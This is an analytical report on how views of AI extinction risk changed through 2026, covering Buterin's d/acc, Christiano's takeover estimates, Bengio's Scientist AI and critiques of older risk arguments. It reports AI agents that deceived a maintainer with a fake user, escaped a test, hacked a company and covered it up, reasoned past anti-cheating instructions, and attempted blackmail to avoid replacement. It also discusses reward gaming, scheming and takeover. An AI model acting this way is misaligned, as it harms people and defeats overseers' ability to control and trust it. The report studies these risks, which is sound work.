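Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, agrees with the optimists that delaying technology is harmful and with Hinton that a superintelligence might kill everyone. He concludes that people should choose which technologies to speed up, which neither camp had been arguing for. He calls this defensive acceleration, or d/acc. When he proposed it in 2023, both accelerationists and people worried about extinction found it broadly reasonable, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

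### The case for technology, and the exception

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for faster technological progress. Buterin answered it a month later with a 10,000-word essay, *My techno-optimism* (2023), Fortune (2023) reported. He agrees with Andreessen about most technology. He points out that life expectancy has risen so much in a century that even the two world wars are only dips on the chart. He thinks delaying technology by even ten years would do great harm, and says he argues for any restraint "with a heavy heart".

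Buterin disagrees with Andreessen about whether technological progress fixes the problems it causes by itself. A new version of a technology often fixes a problem that the last one caused, but he points out that this takes deliberate effort. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it. Solar panels improved so much because decades of concern about the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on them. He doesn't expect profit alone to lead people to such work.

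Buterin makes an exception of AI because he sees it as a new kind of mind that might overtake people, as humans overtook monkeys. He bases his argument for extinction risk on instrumental convergence, and adds that nobody knows how to give a machine the goal of protecting people in a way that would still work in an unexpected situation. He calls all this speculative, but thinks the arguments have held up for over a decade and are worth "worrying at least a little bit" about. He doesn't give his own p(doom) here, but cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers gave, on average, a 5% to 10% chance that AI will kill everyone.

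Buterin writes at least as much about concentrated power. OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he fears that similar technology would let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, control a country. Dictators have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and he credits some of those people's refusals with preventing nuclear wars and allowing the Berlin Wall to open. A robot army would remove that check, and AI surveillance could leave opponents nowhere to regroup. A dictatorship might then last forever, which would also count toward p(doom).

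In an interview with 80,000 Hours in mid-2024, he explained how a small lead in AI could turn into that kind of control. If two projects grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same. If growth is faster than exponential, the leader pulls away. Take an invented rule by which a project's capability, x, grows at a rate equal to x². A project that starts at x₀ will reach, at time t,

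x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t).

Suppose the leader starts at 1.1 and its rival at 1.0, a lead of 10%. By t = 0.9 the leader has reached 110 and the rival 10, so the leader is 11 times as capable. Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies someone's computing power by 100 and helps them make the next discoveries before anyone else.

### What the rule would speed up

D/acc holds that people should speed up technologies that protect ahead of those that do harm, and technologies that spread power ahead of those that concentrate it. Buterin explained the reasoning to 80,000 Hours by comparing technology to geography. On the open Mongolian steppe, people had to conquer or be conquered, while mountains, rivers and seas let societies defend themselves, which made freedom possible. In his comparison, defensive technology gives people the kind of protection that mountains do.

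Pandemics are a good test of the rule. Suppose (the figures are invented) that each person infected with a new virus would pass it to three others. Cleaner indoor air prevents 40% of those infections, and a quickly made vaccine prevents half of the rest. Each case then leads to

3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9

new cases, and the outbreak shrinks. This works whether the virus came from an animal, a laboratory accident or a terrorist, and no government has to watch every biologist to make it work. The rule would therefore direct money and talent to air filters, early detection and vaccines that any country can make. It would not speed up research into making viruses spread more easily, but it would not stop that research either. It also gives no clear answer about general tools, such as software for designing proteins, that could help to make either a vaccine or a toxin.

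Buterin reported progress in January 2025 in "d/acc: one year later", which ChainCatcher republished as *Vitalik's new article* (2025). His examples include open-source vaccines, growing interest in indoor air quality, and Community Notes, the feature that lets users of X attach corrections to misleading posts. He also cites cryptography that lets people prove a fact about themselves, such as their age, without revealing who they are. Most of these would be worth having even if superintelligence never came. This helps explain why the idea has so few opponents, but it also means that approval from both camps is weak evidence that they agree about AI.

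### Liability and a pause as a last resort

According to CryptoRank, Buterin acknowledged in the follow-up that he had written more in the first essay about building good technology than about dealing with bad technology. He added two proposals. The first was legal liability for harm, which could fall on the people who use AI, the deployers who provide it to them as a service, or the developers who build it. CryptoRank notes that he considers user liability compatible with d/acc. Users who have to pay for the damage have a reason to choose safer systems and to protect themselves, and no official has to decide which models may exist. But courts award damages only after the harm. No company could pay for a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, and no lawsuit could follow human extinction.

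His second proposal, in case liability proves too weak, was a way to impose a "soft pause" that would cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that needs fresh signatures every week from several international bodies. Buterin wants the signatures to work for every machine or for none, so that nobody could shut down a rival and keep their own machines running.

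The cut is less drastic than it sounds. If the computing power used for the largest models grows fourfold each year, a 90% cut takes developers back about 1.7 years and a 99% cut about 3.3 years, and they would keep every improvement in method made since then. The pause would only provide time to prepare.

### The debate with Guillaume Verdon

Guillaume Verdon, who founded e/acc under the pseudonym Beff Jezos and runs the hardware company Extropic, debated Buterin on a podcast from Andreessen's firm. The firm's crypto division released the episode on 25 March as *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), and the firm re-released it on 9 April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026).

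According to Coinlive, Buterin said he did not oppose AGI but thought it would be safer arriving in eight years than in four. He would accept a delay of four years but not one of four hundred. He also said that computing power cannot speed up the kinds of progress that depend on people, and pointed to American cities where some residents build advanced technology while others sleep on the street.

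His most important concession was to question whether humanity can choose the eight-year path at all. The hosts' central question in the episode was whether anyone can steer acceleration, and d/acc depends on the answer being yes. If competition sets the pace regardless of what people want, Buterin's preference for eight years can't change it. His rule about direction could still apply, since a society that can't slow AI down can still buy air filters and repair its software.

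Verdon's clearest concession on record came in an earlier debate, with the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy. According to a spectator's notes, *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, Verdon accepted after about an hour that some technologies should possibly be banned. He thus conceded in principle that speed is not always good, but left open whether advanced AI is one of those technologies.

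The two men are closest on open-source AI, which both see as protection against a few companies or governments owning everything. Based on the episode's chapter list, about 18 of its 98 minutes cover open software, open hardware and AI that people run on their own machines, and about eight cover whether to slow AI down. They differed on slowing down. a16z crypto describes Verdon's side as pushing progress forward as quickly as possible, and Buterin's as taking more care, to avoid concentrated power and loss of control.

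### The accelerationist objection

Accelerationists object that people will die during a delay whom AGI could have saved. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would prevent half of those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a generous assumption, 120 million more people would die during a four-year delay, or about 1.5% of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points. That is a modest reduction for anyone who puts the chance at 5% or 10%, though it assumes that people would use the four years well. A four-hundred-year delay would deny the benefits to everyone alive and to some sixteen generations after them, so Buterin can consistently accept a four-year delay and reject a four-hundred-year one.

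Their other complaint, that restraint invites central control, is harder for him to answer because he shares the fear behind it. Coinlive reported that he told Verdon he worries about AI falling into the wrong hands, but that permanent and inescapable authoritarian control is what keeps him awake. A switch that can turn off 99% of the world's AI hardware would be very useful to a would-be dictator. Signatures that cover all machines or none would stop its holders from openly favouring themselves, but a government could still secretly make chips without the lock, and preventing that would take inspectors with considerable power of their own. Buterin's better reply is that the alternative may be worse. In 2023 he ran polls on three platforms asking whether people would rather see a very dangerous technology monopolized or delayed by ten years. To his surprise, respondents on all three overwhelmingly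 chose delay.

Buterin wrote about monopoly again on 28 November 2026 in *Contra Scott on SURA*, a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the advice that AI workers who think their company is endangering the world should quit and tell the public, much as Jacob Coxon did. Alexander prefers what he calls plan C, in which companies that take alignment seriously race ahead of the rest, pause together when AI is about to become dangerous, and use their lead to make one system safe. They release it just before their less careful rivals catch up.

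Buterin answers that this amounts to the nationalist case for racing, since in both cases people who are sure of their own goodness build the dangerous thing first. He asks what happens if everyone who feels sure of being right does the same. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he would rather spread defences widely, split the weights of powerful models among several holders, and keep open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, broadly available. The last proposal conflicts with his worry about AI falling into the wrong hands, because nobody can recall a model once it is public. He accepts more risk of misuse to reduce the risk of permanent control, while many pessimists would do the opposite.

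### Whether defence can hold against superintelligence

Pessimists doubt that d/acc would protect people from superintelligence, the threat they fear most. Smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer did their damage over years, so people had time to notice and respond. If Yudkowsky is right, people would have no chance to correct their first mistake with a superintelligence. Air filters and secure software also protect against attacks that people can foresee, but a much more intelligent attacker would look for one they had not foreseen.

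Buterin's own essay supports this objection. He asks the reader to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old, and expects that most adults could talk the child into signing a paper that sets them free. A superintelligence might persuade its owners just as easily, and no filter or encryption protects against that. He concludes that it is "very hard to escape" an outcome in which humans become the pets of machines. His argument about runaway leads also supports the objection, since an attacker slightly ahead of the defenders could soon be far ahead.

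He has two replies. The first is to buy time through the soft pause. The second, which he presented in 2023 as a possible happy path, is for people to merge with AI, for example through brain-computer interfaces, so that they keep up with it instead of trying to contain something far beyond them. Both replies go beyond ordinary defence, and by making them he largely grants the pessimists' point. Defensive technology is a good answer to people who misuse AI and to systems only somewhat more capable than their opponents, but it may do little more than delay defeat by a true superintelligence.

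### Whether he changed sides

Buterin does not seem to have converted, since he was writing about existential risk well before 2023. In a 2016 essay, he urged cryptocurrency designers and people who study existential risk to learn from each other, because both try to control complicated systems with simple rules. He also says that Alexander has been one of his heroes since he was a teenager, but he mainly took a view of ethics from him, so this is weak evidence of what he expected from AI. No early statement shows him dismissing the danger, which Hinton admits he once did.

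There is a better case for calling d/acc a compromise. Buterin wrote the 2023 essay after watching his friends divide over AI, and hoped to combine the best ideas of both sides. He thanks Nate Soares, from the most pessimistic part of the field, and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm, among others, for comments. But a compromise would propose a speed between those the two sides want, and most of d/acc is instead about which technologies to build and who should control them. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) similarly reads the essay as a synthesis of ideas that people often think are in tension.

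On policy, d/acc is a third position, and it has been stable. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Buterin criticized a developer who had built an AI agent meant to earn money and copy itself, and said that the task was to choose a direction rather than accelerate further. He had said much the same in 2023, but he has since come to support stronger measures. His first essay relied on encouraging good technology, and his second added an emergency brake.

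Buterin's view of the danger puts him at the mild end of the pessimist camp. He takes extinction seriously, fears a permanent dictatorship more, and thinks the market will not avoid either without deliberate choices. This placement rests on his statements rather than a numerical estimate. He also remains unsure how soon superintelligence will come. In a November 2026 essay, he described one school that expects a change as large as the industrial revolution and another that thinks AI may be able to destroy the world within three years. He did not fully agree with either, and rated his confidence in the whole essay as "medium".

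## Later moves toward concern, up to late 2026

Vitalik Buterin's position barely moved between 2023 and 2026. Other people became much more worried in those years, and five of them have explained why in enough detail to identify the cause. They are a programmer, a historian, two writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, and Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the standard methods for training chatbots. By this report's definition, only the programmer and one of the forum writers converted. The historian had no settled view of advanced AI before, and Christiano and the other forum writer were already worried.

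### Borretti's three reasons

Fernando Borretti, a programmer and blogger, used to be "generally optimistic and excited about AI". In *The Education of a Doomer*, Borretti (2026) explains what he believed and why he changed his mind. He published the essay on 8 September, the day Jacob Coxon resigned, so the panic that followed the resignation can't have prompted it.

Borretti had expected alignment to be an ordinary engineering problem that people would solve by experiment. Early language models learned from human writing, could explain why an act was right or wrong, and were too weak to do much harm. But since about 2024, developers have relied mainly on reinforcement learning to improve their best models. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high score. A model can therefore learn to earn high scores without doing what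 its makers wanted. Borretti thinks these agents behave just as Eliezer Yudkowsky said they would, and have become both more capable and harder to understand.

This is a good reason to change one's mind, because the training method that had reassured him no longer shapes the models by itself. His essay offers few examples, but Christiano gave one in Toronto in November, as Shivaune Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*. During a British government safety test, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a software project and then used a fake user to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it.

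Optimists reply that gaming the grader is a fault engineers can find and fix. Christiano partly agrees, according to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026). He thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

Borretti's second reason is political. He used to think he would still find something to do after AGI, because people had automated 99% of the jobs of 1790 and become richer. He now thinks that an AI which does every job better and more cheaply would leave most people without power. Factory workers can sabotage machines and truck drivers can stop deliveries, but people the economy doesn't need would have no such leverage. If AI also fought the wars, a government could be as repressive as it liked.

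*Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (Schlott, 2026) argues from history that technology makes lives better, which is the optimistic answer Borretti gave up. But after earlier waves of automation, people moved to work that machines couldn't do, and a fully general AI might leave no such work. A better reply is that democracies already support pensioners, who produce little. But pensioners can vote, and a government that ignored their votes would need human officials and soldiers to go along with it. Borretti's worry depends on AI replacing those officials and soldiers as well.

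The third reason is that people may willingly hand over control. Borretti finds it easy to believe that companies and countries that give AI more power may outcompete the rest. He now also believes the stronger claim that AI will seem so wise and capable that people will prefer its decisions. He came to this view gradually, as he kept seeing AI-written articles and code, and even an AI-written paper against using language models in mathematics, and noticed how many people consult a chatbot before a major decision.

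That evidence shows that people give up some independence for convenience when little is at stake, but it is weak evidence that they would hand over an army. People defer to doctors too, but they keep the right to change doctors. The danger Borretti describes begins only when a society can no longer reverse its decision.

Neither the second nor the third reason requires an AI with hostile aims. Both would count toward p(doom) if the loss of power were permanent. Borretti gives no estimate of p(doom), but he states both his old and new beliefs, which is enough to call his change a conversion.

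### Whether good forecasters deserve trust about danger

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman changed his mind about AI risk after comparing people's past predictions about AI. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) recalls that for years he believed the critics who called AI a con, and that when he met young researchers working on rogue AI, he thought it was a waste of talent. Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI business, had repeatedly said that the technology had peaked. The engineer Dan Luu checked 26 of Zitron's predictions and found all but one wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, had written in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and do tasks on their own, and hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots.

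Bregman also cites METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. It reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speedup. He concludes that the world is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's scenario.

His essay, published on 11 November, gives prominence to the hundreds of open mathematical problems that OpenAI's systems had recently solved. Those results may have strengthened his view but can't have started it, because he was already warning of existential risks from AI in his final BBC Reith Lecture, which Ideas carried in a January podcast episode, *Why AI needs limits so humans can flourish* (2026). He had thought the technology was mostly hype, so he was entering the dispute for the first time, as a pessimist, rather than changing sides in the strict sense.

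The comparison of records supports a weaker conclusion than he draws. By his own account, the successful forecasters looked at a graph of AI progress and assumed that the line would keep going up. There is no such graph of AI catastrophes to extend. The prediction that AI will kill people comes from an argument about goals and control, and someone who is excellent at extending trends can still get that argument wrong. The record is therefore evidence about P(A), and about when such powerful AI might arrive, but it is little evidence about P(C | A), the chance of catastrophe if it does. Better evidence about P(A) can still move a person between camps, as it did with Bengio, but that doesn't require trusting the forecasters' opinions about the danger.

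The comparison also leaves out the pessimists' most relevant rivals, accelerationists who predicted the same rapid progress but expect it to go well. Zitron's mistakes discredit the view that AI is hype, but such an accelerationist has as good a record as Kokotajlo. Choosing between those two would require predictions on which they differed, such as whether capable agents would deceive their supervisors. Pessimists have made some correct predictions of this kind, which support their case better than the graph does. Picking one bad forecaster and one good one after the event also exaggerates the gap between their groups.

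Scott Alexander, the blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made the same argument against the psychologist Steven Pinker, a longstanding sceptic of doom scenarios. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) recalls that Pinker guessed in 2022 that larger models would keep failing at simple problems, and doubted in 2023 that AI would improve exponentially. Both guesses were wrong. But Pinker's main argument, which Alexander quotes, is that intelligence isn't a single quantity of power, that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

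Pinker's record is a good reason to ignore his predictions about where progress will stop, but it doesn't refute his point about experiments, which could limit how fast even a brilliant machine builds a new weapon. Alexander answers the other half of the argument by saying that, across generations of AI, the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

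Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, replied by challenging the pessimists' own dates. He wrote in late November that *AI 2027* had named 2027 as the single most likely year, and that 2027 was about six weeks away. This is a fair test of the pessimists' timeline, though he acknowledges that their median dates were later. It does not yet test their view of the danger, because in the passage he quotes the AI kills most people in mid-2030.

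### How one estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42%

One of the forum writers published a p(doom) of 3.38% in 2025 and 17.42% a year later, and showed enough of the calculations to explain the change. The writer started from eleven claims, such as "AGI isn't coming soon" and "intelligence yields moral goodness", any of which would prevent doom if true. In 2025, the writer multiplied the chances that each claim is false and got 37.5%. The writer thought this was far too high and cut it by more than a factor of ten, because earlier prophecies of the end of the world had failed, AI developers and government officials seemed calm, and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) gave very low estimates.

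In 2026 the writer's probabilities for the eleven claims multiplied to 42.22%. A year of AI news had raised the result by less than five percentage points. The writer now thought it less likely that intelligence brings goodness, because AI systems had done things they admitted were wrong. But the writer was more hopeful that people would catch and stop a dangerous AI, because several alarming but limited incidents had drawn a strong response.

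The bigger change was in the discount. The writer dropped the first two reasons for it altogether and kept only the superforecasters, whose median estimate was a 0.88% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Giving that figure a weight of 60% produces

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

Applying the same formula to the previous year's 37.5% gives 15.53%. So about 12 points of the estimate's 14-point rise come from the new method, and only about two from the new evidence on the eleven claims. The writer acknowledges this and admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary. Giving the superforecasters the previous year's 80% weight would have produced an estimate of 9.1%.

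By the numbers this is a conversion, but mostly the writer has changed whom to trust. Some of that is reasonable, because the calm of insiders was no longer reassuring once more than a thousand of them had asked the government to help slow things down. Giving less weight to superforecasters is more debatable. They had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did, and the writer suspects that they underrate the danger too. This is Bregman's argument in reverse, and it has the same weakness. It works only to the extent that the superforecasters gave low odds of catastrophe because they expected slow progress.

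An optimist would add that the alternative to trusting superforecasters is trusting a chain of eleven untested guesses. Superforecasters at least have a record, even if it is on shorter-term questions. The objection is strong enough that the 17.42% deserves less confidence than its two decimal places suggest, and the writer doesn't claim much for it.

### When a predicted accident happens

The other forum writer works for an AI safety organisation and had for years accepted much of the case for worry without feeling worried. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post from September 2026, describes reading Yudkowsky's arguments in 2022, finding them intellectually convincing and doing little about them. The writer later settled on a p(doom) of 5% to 15%, "purely in a kind of emotional vibes way".

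An incident that summer changed this. Futrelle (2026) recounts in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* that a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, hacked another company and tried to cover it up. Futrelle, who was already somewhat worried, now thinks that a serious loss of control is the default outcome unless society responds, but that it probably will respond. The post gives no new number, and Futrelle still expects the city below the plane window to be there in fifty years.

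An incident can reasonably move someone who had already accepted an argument that predicted it, if they thought the argument was plausible but weren't sure of it. Suppose a person gives the pessimists' account of how AI agents behave a 10% chance of being right. She would have expected such an incident by now with 80% probability if the account is right and 40% if it is wrong. The incident is then twice as likely if the account is right, so her odds double from 1:9 to 2:9, and her 10% becomes about 18%. If she had thought the incident equally likely either way, it should not change her estimate.

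The forum writer had not expected this. While helping to make a video about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the writer had laughed at the idea that an AI would decide to escape during a laboratory evaluation. An event that contradicts a confident prediction is evidence that ought to change the view behind it. The writer also learned, as further evidence, that some agents had reasoned their way past an explicit instruction not to cheat, and that OpenAI had understood less of what was going on than the writer had thought possible.

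A dry table of the same facts would justify the same change of view, so the story's vividness adds no evidence. The writer argues that the earlier calm came from a wish for an emotionally tolerable position, not from evidence, and that the incident removed a "protective emotional buffer". Correcting a bias is worth doing, but the writer also admits to bending opinions to fit gut feelings, and those feelings now favour concern.

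Optimists have several answers. LeCun blamed the incident on badly designed sandboxes. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, suspects that the industry spreads frightening stories to attract investment, since someone from it seems to predict doom whenever AI drops out of the news. That may be true of some executives, but it fits this incident poorly, because the forum writer complains that OpenAI disclosed things only when outsiders forced it to.

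The best optimistic reply is that the warning system worked. People discovered what the agents had done, nobody died, and politicians began to pay attention. The writer who gave the 17.42% estimate drew this lesson from the year's incidents. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the hack, reached a much darker conclusion. Futrelle quotes her as writing that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The optimistic reply holds for failures that people can see, but she fears that future agents could cover their tracks better and that companies could hide the problem, so there may never be another warning as clear.

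### Christiano's shorter timeline

Paul Christiano carries more weight in this dispute than the other four. He led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 he joined the board and safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Two months later he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. He defined a takeover as AI systems being in charge and pursuing their own goals, with people who wanted to stop them as helpless as one person against the US military.

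Paul Christiano's warning was less of a reversal than it sounded, because his published estimates from 2023, set out in *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, were already high. When he gave a milder version of the warning in September, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) described him as a longstanding believer that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. Within the AI safety community, he was indeed the optimist compared with Yudkowsky.

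| Date | Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | An AI takeover at any time | 22% |
| 2023 | Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| 2023 | Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | 4% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control within three years | 15% |
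| November 2026 | A takeover within one year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| November 2026 | A takeover within three years, if development goes as fast as possible | About 50% |

The September figures come from Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, and the November figures from Patel and Wells. The recent figures are no higher than the early ones, but they cover only a few years rather than all of the future. In 2023 Christiano told Patel there was a 15% chance that by 2030 AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy. Multiplying that by the 22% gives a takeover risk of about 3% by 2030. His September estimate of 15% by 2029 is about five times as high.

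A shorter timeline can account for nearly all of that increase. He told Patel in November that there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. If the chance stayed at one in three in each of the next three years, it would add up to

1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 70%,

and 70% of 22% is 15%. The match is partly luck, since he never said that the chance would stay constant and he describes all his numbers as rough. It does show that he need not have changed his mind about how dangerous superintelligence would be. Even the 50% is less of a departure than it looks, because in 2023 he put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent one. Racing ahead isn't quite the same as making no effort, so he may have become somewhat more pessimistic about P(C | A) too. Either way, this is a change of degree within the pessimist camp.

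When asked what had changed his view, he cited METR's findings about Anthropic and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month, according to Ana Maria Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). METR's report came out between his September and November statements, so it could explain why his one-year figure rose. Some commenters on the September statement had worried that a seat on OpenAI's board would make him soften his public statements. His public estimate of the risk instead more than doubled, though he stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen.

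Christiano expects AI that can automate AI research to improve itself in a loop, which might produce more progress in algorithms within six months than the field has made in nearly a decade. Optimists doubt that the loop will be that strong. Pinker's point about experiments applies here, because a system inside a data centre can't observe most of the world. Christiano replies that even a system trained entirely there could become too capable for people to control. Patel asked why the companies' revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. Christiano calls the evidence for the loop very uncertain. If the loop turns out to be weak, his timeline should lengthen again, and most of the increase in his near-term estimate would disappear.

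## Moves away from expecting doom

While Fernando Borretti and Rutger Bregman grew more worried about AI, other people grew less worried. Some had found a technical plan they believed in. Others had come to doubt the theory behind their fears, or had noticed that AI systems behaved better than they expected. Most of them are still pessimists. The two clearest exceptions are David Shapiro, a YouTuber who had written a book about making superintelligence benevolent, and a blogger who had feared superintelligence since about 2016. Most of these people changed their minds before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked another company, so their reasons may no longer hold.

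### Bengio's plan for an AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio said in January 2026 that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Three years earlier, he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how to fix the problem (Goldman, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*). He now puts his hope in what he calls Scientist AI, which his nonprofit, LawZero, has been working on since June 2025.

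The plan starts from an explanation of how AI systems acquire goals that nobody wanted. Bengio named two sources in a February interview with the podcast Silicon Valley Girl (2026): models imitate people, who don't want to die, and companies train models to plan, which gives a system with a task to finish a reason to keep itself running. In one Anthropic simulation, a Claude model found planted files about its coming replacement and fake emails about an affair involving the engineer in charge. It tried to blackmail the engineer, though nobody had told it to protect itself. Bengio says nobody knows which source explains such behavior.

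Scientist AI is meant to remove both. Its developers would train it to understand the world and give honest probabilities, without rewarding it for pleasing a user or getting anything done. If someone asked whether a drug would damage the liver, it would estimate the chance, with no goal of getting the drug sold or keeping it off the market. Bengio thinks such a system could speed up research. It could also estimate how likely an AI agent's proposed action is to cause serious harm, so that people can block the action if the risk is too high.

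As a supervisor, it would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose (the figures are invented) that it allows any action with up to a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and that agents take a million actions right at that limit. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

The limit would therefore have to be much stricter, and the system would have to estimate the odds of events so rare that it has hardly any examples to learn from.

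Bengio admits that few researchers who work on catastrophic risk share his optimism. One reason for doubt is that a predictor without goals can easily become part of a system that has them. A user could ask it which steps would most likely bring about some result, then have another program carry them out. Bengio accepts a version of this worry, saying that even a safe method could be dangerous in the wrong hands. He has recruited a board to help keep his work from becoming "a tool of domination".

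Another reason is that companies make money from agents that do people's work, and Bengio himself calls the pressure to automate "irresistible". He is "very confident" that someone can build an AI without hidden goals, but that doesn't mean he expects the leading companies to use one. Suppose he gave the method a 60% chance of working in time, and a 25% chance of being adopted if it works. It would then remove the danger in 15% of cases, and a p(doom) of 20% would fall only to 17%.

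Bengio's mood also began to improve before his opinion changed. He told Silicon Valley Girl that he first felt better when he stopped dwelling on what would happen to his children and grandchild and asked what he could do about it. That is a sensible way to deal with fear, but it isn't evidence that the danger is smaller. The research plan could be such evidence, but Bengio is judging his own project and could again be avoiding thoughts that threaten his self-image.

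Bengio became more hopeful but stayed in the pessimist camp. In the same February interview, he said that progress could accelerate if AI became as good at AI research as the best humans, and in November he was still warning about huge dangers. His hope and his warnings are consistent, because he thinks a solution exists but fears nobody will use it in time.

### Hinton's maternal machines

Geoffrey Hinton's hope rests on a less developed idea. In 2025 he built on his example of a mother controlled by her baby and proposed that developers give AI something like maternal instincts, so that a superintelligence able to overpower people would not want to.

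Building AI that cares for humans as a mother does would avoid a weakness of most safety plans, which need people to keep restraining a system smarter than they are. But nobody knows how to train maternal care into a machine or check that it is there. Such an AI might also overrule people as mothers overrule their children, keeping everyone safe but never letting them decide anything important again. Some pessimists would count that as a catastrophe too.

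Hinton's stated odds don't show whether the idea has made him less worried. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him putting the existential threat at more than 50% in April 2024, and on another occasion calling 10% within 20 years a reasonable number. His lower figures from October 2026 may refer to different periods and outcomes, so the apparent fall from 50% means little. His descriptions of the risk have been more consistent than his odds, and he remains a pessimist, though he has an idea for a solution. Shivaune Field reported that at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that superintelligence is closer than people expected and that we do not know how to keep it under control.

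### Language models and the older theory

Other people became less worried because they stopped believing an argument. In the older theory of AI risk, which owes most to Eliezer Yudkowsky and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a powerful AI is an expected-utility maximizer. It gives every possible outcome, o, a score, U(o), and chooses the action, a, with the highest average score:

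EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome if it takes that action. If the score counts only paperclips, a world with one more paperclip and no people in it beats a world full of people. The danger comes from anything that the designers left out of U, because a strong enough maximizer will sacrifice it.

Reading *Superintelligence* made one member of the AI safety community less worried about doom, the opposite of the book's usual effect. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms*, apparently from 2024, says that its writer had picked up a high p(doom) from Yudkowsky's essays and had lived with alignment researchers. Bostrom imagined a programmer writing a formal test of success and the AI searching for anything that passed it, however horrible. But people now describe what they want in ordinary language, and the models are remarkably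 good at understanding what they mean. The writer concludes that many very high estimates of p(doom) date from a time when hardly anyone could imagine a general intelligence that wasn't a maximizer.

This is a good reason to lower an estimate that depended on the theory, though it doesn't show that language models are safe. The writer accepts that the models may have hidden goals or become dangerous in some other way. The writer had held on to the high p(doom) for months, partly from fear of losing status among friends, but that loss mostly didn't happen. The change was probably a conversion, since the writer now calls the new view relatively optimistic, but the essay gives no figures, and the writer stayed in safety research.

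Alex Turner had more invested in the older theory. He had written his doctorate on reinforcement learning and proved theorems about when AI systems tend to seek power. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, from early 2024, he says that a confusion about reward led him to waste thousands of hours on them. Bostrom had written that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that tries to maximize its reward. Turner replies that reward is a tool for adjusting the network. In simplified form, after each action

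new weights = old weights + (step size × reward × direction),

where "direction" is the change that would make the action more likely next time. Nothing in the rule says that the network must come to want reward, though Turner grants that human brains learn in a somewhat similar way and that people do care about things closely tied to their own rewards.

Turner also criticizes an argument that training will probably produce a "schemer", an AI that behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later. According to the argument, an honest system needs fairly specific goals to score well, while a schemer can have almost any goal, because it will behave well for tactical reasons. There are therefore many more possible schemers than honest systems.

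Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, whom Turner quotes at length, answer with an experiment in which researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. The network saw 992 problems. The number of different ways to answer all 100 million that get those 992 right is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992).

If training picked one of these solutions at random, the network would get about one in 19,999 unseen problems right, or 0.005%. Instead, it learned to add. Training strongly favors some solutions over others, so you can't tell which one it will find by counting the possibilities.

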